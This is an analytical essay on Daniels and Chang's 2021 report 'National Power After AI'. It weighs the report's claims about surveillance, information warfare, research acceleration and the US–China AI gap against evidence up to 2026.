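The Pentagon's GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI models, is a partial test. At the start of President Trump's second term, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, mostly models that the military had developed. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. By September 2026, according to Harper, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff had used it, and about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher number from the same week. The two figures can't both be right if they count the same people, since weekly users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform.

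On either count, adoption was very fast, and it went through commercial providers, as Daniels and Chang had suggested it might. They had pointed out that the government's own supercomputers were specialised for other work and hard to share. Fast adoption doesn't show that the department has adapted in the sense they meant, because user numbers don't measure the quality of its data or its defences against poisoning. There are some signs of caution. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT joined the platform only after months of security testing, and then for unclassified work. The department also plans to put the most advanced models on its secret and top secret networks, where mistakes would do more harm.

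### Population

"National Power After AI" extends its comparison with the Industrial Revolution to population. It argues that AI will take over routine mental work, such as working out which vehicles need maintenance or searching through satellite images, so armed forces could operate with fewer people. In a major war, autonomous weapons might reduce the number of soldiers a country has to send into combat. Defence planners might come to count those weapons and the domestic supply of AI chips as they once counted men of military age.

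Daniels and Chang say that population will still matter. It supplies taxpayers, customers and future scientists as well as soldiers. They don't settle which country would benefit if it mattered less. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so the change should favour the United States. But China is ageing, and machines that replace workers would relieve one of its main economic problems. The net effect depends on how quickly each country automates.

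### Scientists and engineers

Daniels and Chang expect AI to be a "force multiplier" for scientists and engineers. AI can search huge numbers of possible designs, run laboratory robots, and extract findings from millions of articles in many languages. Google had already used a deep learning system to lay out the circuits of its next AI chips. The May 2021 data brief had found AI-related work in fast-growing research across many fields. Daniels and Chang conclude that AI will increase the advantage of countries that have or can attract a disproportionate share of the world's best researchers.

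The conclusion depends on whether AI multiplies scientists' output or replaces their work. A country with twice as many scientists as its rival keeps a two-to-one lead if AI triples the output of every scientist in both countries. If both countries can instead add the same, much larger amount of AI research labour, the lead almost disappears, and access to compute may matter more than the number of scientists.

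Daniels and Chang's own examples are evidence both that AI replaces skilled work and that it complements it. They write that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, removed the need for slow, skilled laboratory work. It replaced some of what structural biologists did but made the biologists who use those structures more productive. Google's layout system outperformed human engineers at one stage of chip design, which may have made their work on the other stages more valuable.

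AI's effect on a country's need for researchers depends largely on how people test new ideas. In biology and engineering, testing usually takes an experiment or a prototype, so a flood of ideas from AI would leave a country needing more people and laboratories. In mathematics a computer can check a proof, so AI could take over more of the work. AI research falls somewhere in between because it needs experiments, but they run on chips. Tadepalli's model counts human and AI labour as a single input. If that is right, a country with few AI researchers but plenty of compute could use that compute to make up much of the shortfall.

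Daniels and Chang wrote that AI might solve puzzles that had defeated the best human minds, but they did not consider how such systems would affect the value of those minds. Their multiplier claim is more likely to hold in biology and engineering than in mathematics or AI research. If AI gets better at designing and running experiments, the claim will become weaker in the laboratory sciences too.

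### Invention or diffusion?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a different account of how technology changes the balance of power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that spread it through the whole economy, which need not be the ones that invented it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and scientific research, but the United States was better at training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and spreading machine tools across industries, and it became the leading economic power.

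Daniels and Chang partly agree with Ding, since in their theory an innovation changes the environment only after it is widely adopted, and organisations have to adapt to benefit. But they emphasise the best scientists, while in Ding's theory a broad base of competent engineers and technicians matters more. If Ding is right, population would be somewhat more important again, provided a country educates its people well.

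Ding's view is stronger if AI makes expert ideas less scarce, because the advantage then passes to whoever can put them to use. His argument would be weaker if a lead in inventing AI made it easier to extend that lead. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Tadepalli puts AI's share at under half, because Anthropic would also have increased its research compute. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the lower share is compatible with some feedback, which was much weaker with machine tools.

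### Chang's dissertation and the report's reception

Chang's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence and the US–China Balance of Power*, is dated June 2021, a month before the report, and provides some of the magnitudes that the report lacks. In one essay, Chang (2021) simulated a nuclear war in which the United States tries to destroy China's land-based mobile missile launchers. Better tracking with AI reduced the area that American weapons would have to cover by a factor of 10 to 100, which was enough for a successful first strike when Chinese forces were on low to medium alert. China could take countermeasures, and Chang expected nuclear tensions to rise as a result. The simulation depends on its assumptions, but it shows why the weight of a factor has to be worked out separately for each contest, since the same tracking software might make little difference in a trade dispute.

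In another essay, on compute, Chang concluded that if autonomous weapons became decisive, control of advanced chip production would "almost certainly" let the United States make better use of them for at least ten years. He thought China could not make up the difference by taking chips from its civilian economy or using older ones. The forecast runs to 2031 and assumes that the United States and its allies keep that control, though selling advanced chips to China could weaken it.

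The report seems to have drawn little public comment. The fullest documented response is a 2021 column in The Japan Times by Brad Glosserman, a security analyst at Tama University in Japan. He called it "an intriguing new study" and summarised its three effects accurately, without questioning them. He then went further than Daniels and Chang, arguing that governments would need to control technologies that can shift the balance of power even if they have no military use. Export controls traditionally apply to goods with a military use, he said, so governments had never done this before. He also warned that building an industry is considerably easier than taking one apart without damaging it, and he wanted allies to plan their controls together. There is no sign, in his column or elsewhere, that the report influenced the chip controls that followed.

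## National Power After AI, 2021: state aims and the long-term US–China outlook

Daniels and Chang use the example of industrialisation to argue that AI could change states' goals. Before industrialisation, productivity in farming and manufacturing grew slowly, which made conquest attractive. They think the faster growth that followed and access to foreign trade help explain why wars of conquest have become rarer, though they acknowledge other causes.

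The timing fits this account poorly, because industrial powers seized colonies across Africa and Asia in the late nineteenth century, and Germany and Japan fought for territory in the 1930s and 1940s. Industry reduced a rich economy's need for conquest, but it also made conquest easier for strong armies. Nuclear weapons have also discouraged large wars since 1945. The history therefore supports the modest claim that an innovation can give states a new way to pursue old aims, though they may take generations to prefer it.

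For AI, Daniels and Chang describe two "worrying possibilities", a broad movement towards authoritarian rule and greater use of information warfare.

### The authoritarian temptation

Autocrats often face a trade-off, because free markets make a country richer but can weaken the ruler's control. AI might ease this trade-off. Daniels and Chang expect this to create an "authoritarian temptation" for the many states that could still become either democratic or authoritarian.

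Their main argument is that software makes surveillance cheaper. When people do the watching, each additional citizen requires more labour. In East Germany, more than 1.5 percent of the population worked for the secret police, the Stasi, as staff or informers. At that rate, China would need about 21 million people. Software that analyses camera footage, social media posts and bank records is expensive to develop, but monitoring one more person with it costs little. The saving is therefore largest in populous countries. A small state can also benefit by buying a system another country has already paid to develop.

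Daniels and Chang expected China to keep exporting surveillance technology through the 2020s and 2030s. Its government was already collecting face scans and DNA, and the pandemic gave it more data. Chinese companies could use this data to build better tools, which would help the state collect and manage still more. Earlier CSET research had found that more than 80 countries had adopted Chinese surveillance technology since 2008.

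The number of adopting countries doesn't show what their governments did with the technology, or whether they became more repressive. Democracies use similar tools. The British Home Office promotes live facial recognition as a way to catch "high-harm offenders", in material cited in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). Courts and elections can limit how the police use these tools, so the temptation to use them for repression is probably greatest where those limits are already weak.

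A second, more speculative argument is that AI could make state intervention in markets less damaging by improving forecasts. Daniels and Chang point out that Walmart's internal logistics resemble a small planned economy and that California uses AI to predict electricity demand. The classic objection to central planning is that nobody can optimise a whole economy. They don't expect AI to remove that objection, partly because of corruption and the way organisations work.

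These examples support state planning less than they seem to, because Walmart plans inside a market, where it learns costs from competing suppliers' prices. A government that overrides prices destroys some of the information its forecasts depend on. AI is more likely to help a state that intervenes in particular markets than one that tries to replace them.

Daniels and Chang also have doubts about the cost argument. In an endnote, they cite evidence from the same study of the Stasi that surveillance reduced economic activity by eroding trust. But they argue that automated surveillance could plausibly avoid this, since the Stasi's informers were people's colleagues, friends and relatives. They may be right, but people who think their phones are monitored might also become reluctant to share ideas or start a business.

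The most confident prediction in "National Power After AI" is the narrower one that Chinese elites at least believe AI may help them control society. That belief may be enough for a theory of what states pursue, because a government that expects AI to let it control society cheaply will invest in it whether or not it works.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes the systems in more detail. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform reportedly links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and checks continuously for behaviour that the authorities regard as a sign of instability. The Sharp Eyes programme combines cameras, number-plate readers and mapping software. The paper's case study uses seven categories of ChatGPT prompts, each aimed at an ability that such systems use, such as tracing a person's social network. It starts from the premise that widely available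 language models can already do much of this work, including sorting text and writing code. If so, the fixed cost of surveillance has fallen since 2021, and a government may depend less on Chinese suppliers.

A case study of prompts can't show how much money a police force saves or whether a regime lasts longer. Errors also offset some of the savings on labour. The Chinese platform sometimes led to interventions based on probabilistic results. If a system wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of China's population, officials would have about 1.4 million false alarms to investigate or ignore.

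### Information warfare

The second possibility is that AI makes it easier to influence foreign populations and disrupt their economies. Daniels and Chang give Taiwan as an example. If AI systems could decisively sway mass opinion, China might still aim to absorb the island but conclude that its best chance was now to invest heavily in propaganda.

"National Power After AI" uses a market example from 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted false news. American trading algorithms reacted, and shares briefly lost about $130 billion in value. The hackers didn't need AI to write the message. The attack worked because the account was trusted and machines were reading it. Making text easier to generate would add little to such an attack, but more automated trading could make the damage worse.

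Daniels and Chang's longer-term worry is what the data scientist Chris Wiggins calls "reality jamming", synthetic disinformation optimised and targeted at particular people across the web. Researchers have since tested parts of this idea in large experiments, though mostly on domestic politics.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move each person towards a set position, and participants rated their agreement before and after on a percentage scale. Conversations averaged nine minutes. The study mainly compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

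- The same models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a written 200-word message.
- In one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.
- Telling models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points.
- Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points on average.
- A tenfold increase in the scale of the model added about 1.6 points.

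The results partly confirm the worry, since AI can change political opinions and some of the change lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. But individual targeting, which is central to reality jamming, made little difference.

A small open model became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one once researchers added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. A country therefore doesn't need the best AI or the most compute to use AI persuasion as a weapon, and a lead in AI gives little protection against it.

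In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. Chatbots raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for lower in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage increased opposition to it by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because the video failed to play and the researchers had to adjust a result from an earlier study. The chatbots also had an advantage in time, since a seven-turn conversation holds people's attention for longer than a short video.

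Neither experiment tested foreign influence. The participants had agreed to take part, and the issues were domestic. A foreign government first has to get people to listen, usually while hiding who it is, and local politicians can respond. People's views on who should govern them are probably harder to change than their views on college fees.

Suspicion of the speaker can also make arguments less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots argued against misconceptions. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.2 points on a 0–4 scale. A warning that the model was biased towards the other party clearly weakened the effect in four topic areas, but barely in two others. A Taiwanese voter who knew that Beijing was behind a chatbot would probably discount its arguments too, so China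 would have good reason to hide its role. The experiments make the Taiwan scenario more plausible than it was in 2021, but they are far from showing that propaganda could decide the island's future.

Daniels and Chang leave three questions about democracies open. The first is whether modern information technology makes majorities less tolerant of dissent. The second is whether democracies gain more from open disagreement than they lose through information attacks. The third concerns the assumption in Western institutions that individuals are the best judges of their own interests, which becomes harder to maintain if machines can predict or shape people's choices better than people can themselves.

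### Recommendations and the long-term forecast

The advice to the US government follows from the theory, and much of it is about adapting American institutions:

- Study how other countries use AI, especially rivals and medium-sized states that are changing quickly.
- Lead in producing, using and sharing compute.
- Reform how the Defense Department and intelligence agencies manage data, and support AI engineering as a rigorous discipline.
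- Train people in both AI and other fields, and admit more highly skilled immigrants.
- Promote democracy through technology, for instance by developing AI that depends less on centralised data, and help institutions adapt faster to information attacks.
- Learn from rivals without assuming they think like Americans, and share insights with allies before expecting them to copy US policy.

Daniels and Chang add that AI may change what America's allies want, and they suggest this could be the most significant point. For example, an ally with an ageing population might come to value automation above almost everything else and buy it from the cheapest seller. Unfortunately, the paper doesn't work through any such case, even though its advice on sharing compute depends on allies wanting what the United States offers.

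The democracy proposal looks harder to carry out now than in 2021, because Washington has limited power to shape AI in favour of democracies when other governments can download capable Chinese models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, as by far the largest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

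The forecast for the two countries is short, and Daniels and Chang call it speculation:

| Country | Next 10 to 20 years | Longer term |
|---|---|---|
| China | Dynamic organisations, built since about 2000, may keep adapting well | Intellectual conformity under one-party rule makes change harder, and the benefits of those organisations fade |
| United States | Institutional sclerosis slows learning, especially in the first decade, and AI may make it worse | Pluralism, capacity for self-renewal and access to global talent remain strong |

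*National Power After AI* concludes that America's main problems look more temporary and its advantages more enduring. It calls this a "favorable outlook achievable with thinking and work today", so the outlook depends on reform. The conclusion also fits the 2020 space report's preference for building on American strengths.

The judgement assumes that American sclerosis can be cured but Chinese conformity cannot. The evidence that sclerosis can be cured is mostly that the United States has renewed itself before. But China has also changed course under the same party, so past renewal is a reason for some confidence in both countries. China began major economic reforms in 1979, and by the figures Daniels and Chang cite, its share of world output rose from 2.3 percent in 1980 to 18.3 percent in 2017.

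Political conformity may also do less harm to technology than the forecast assumes, because a state can punish political dissent and still let engineers compete fiercely over how to build a model. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American AI developers compared with a changing group of dozens in China. This is some evidence for the dynamic organisations in the forecast. Their benefits may still fade later, as the forecast predicts, but the count suggests that this could take a long time.

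There is also a tension within the theory. The authoritarian temptation depends on AI easing the conflict between political control and economic growth, but that would also reduce the harm to growth that Daniels and Chang expect to hold China back. They could reply that surveillance preserves order without producing new ideas, so conformity would still hurt innovation. That reply is fairly strong as long as new ideas come mainly from people, but it weakens as AI does more of the research.

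### If an early lead compounds

Daniels and Chang wrote the paper partly to counter what they call "a broad race", the view that whichever side uses AI soonest and most will win. They object that it overlooks the accidents and vulnerabilities that come with AI, and assumes the technology makes existing forces and companies, say, 10 percent better.

A stronger version of the race view avoids the second objection. AI can help with AI research, so the leader's better models may help it build the next ones faster. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The first country to achieve this acceleration might gain a large military or economic advantage before its rival could adapt.

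This can happen even if the lead stays the same length in months. Suppose that China follows the same path as the United States, seven months behind. At the old pace, China is behind by seven months of progress. If both countries move twice as fast, the same delay equals 14 months of progress at the old pace, and if they move ten times as fast, it equals almost six years.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Its central estimate was that the company's pace on well-specified tasks had doubled, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The study lasted eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 percent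 of the added speed, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimated acceleration to 1.4. Anthropic's models were also not yet contributing very significantly on their own to the most important parts of training. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

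Google DeepMind's reports are more mixed. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, the lab found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The difference between the two statements may reflect different definitions or a real change. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gives an early answer of no. AI is probably accelerating research at some companies, but people still do essential parts of it.

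### How far behind China is

The size of the US lead depends on whether analysts measure it in time or in test scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, a US government agency put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model to date, about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months, and named export controls among the causes.

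The gap looks much smaller in percentage terms. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March and described the gap as "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October.

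Both kinds of figure can be right, because gaining a few percent on a test may take months of work, especially near the maximum score. Time is the better measure for the race argument, and China is probably six to nine months behind. These figures cover released models, and a company's unreleased ones may be further ahead.

### A theory of decades in a fast decade

Daniels and Chang wrote that the shift to machine help with mental work would "span decades". They thought industrialisation was revolutionary because it eventually changed so much, even though the change was slow. Their theory also assumes that an innovation spreads widely before it reorders the world. If one country gained a decisive advantage within a few years, before the technology spread, the theory would not account for the most important event.

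The best reply on their behalf, which is a reconstruction and not their own, is that a better model does not automatically give a state more power. A government still has to secure the model, supply it with good data and reorganise its staff. Factories and weapons take time to build even when the designs are excellent. Meanwhile, the technology spreads. In cybersecurity, where a lead would matter a great deal, the best open-weight models match the top closed models from only six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If rivals can copy a lead within a year, a state has to turn it into lasting power very quickly.

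The two countries also have somewhat different strategies. Analysts at JPMorganChase describe the United States as betting on the most advanced models and China on cheap, "good enough" ones that its whole economy can adopt. Daniels and Chang predicted this kind of asymmetry, which a ranking of the best models would not show.

The reply is persuasive at the speeds measured so far. At twice the old pace, a seven-month delay is serious but probably survivable for a large country. At ten times the pace, the reply would be much weaker, particularly in cyber operations, where a better model can be useful almost immediately and needs few new factories.

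Faster AI progress also weakens the favourable forecast for the United States, even if the theory behind it still holds. Daniels and Chang expected sclerosis to harm the United States over the next decade and Chinese conformity to matter most later. If AI decides the competition by the early 2030s, it will do so while the United States is in its weak period and China still benefits from its dynamic organisations. The American case would then depend much more on the country's present lead in models and chips than on the enduring strengths that Daniels and Chang emphasised.
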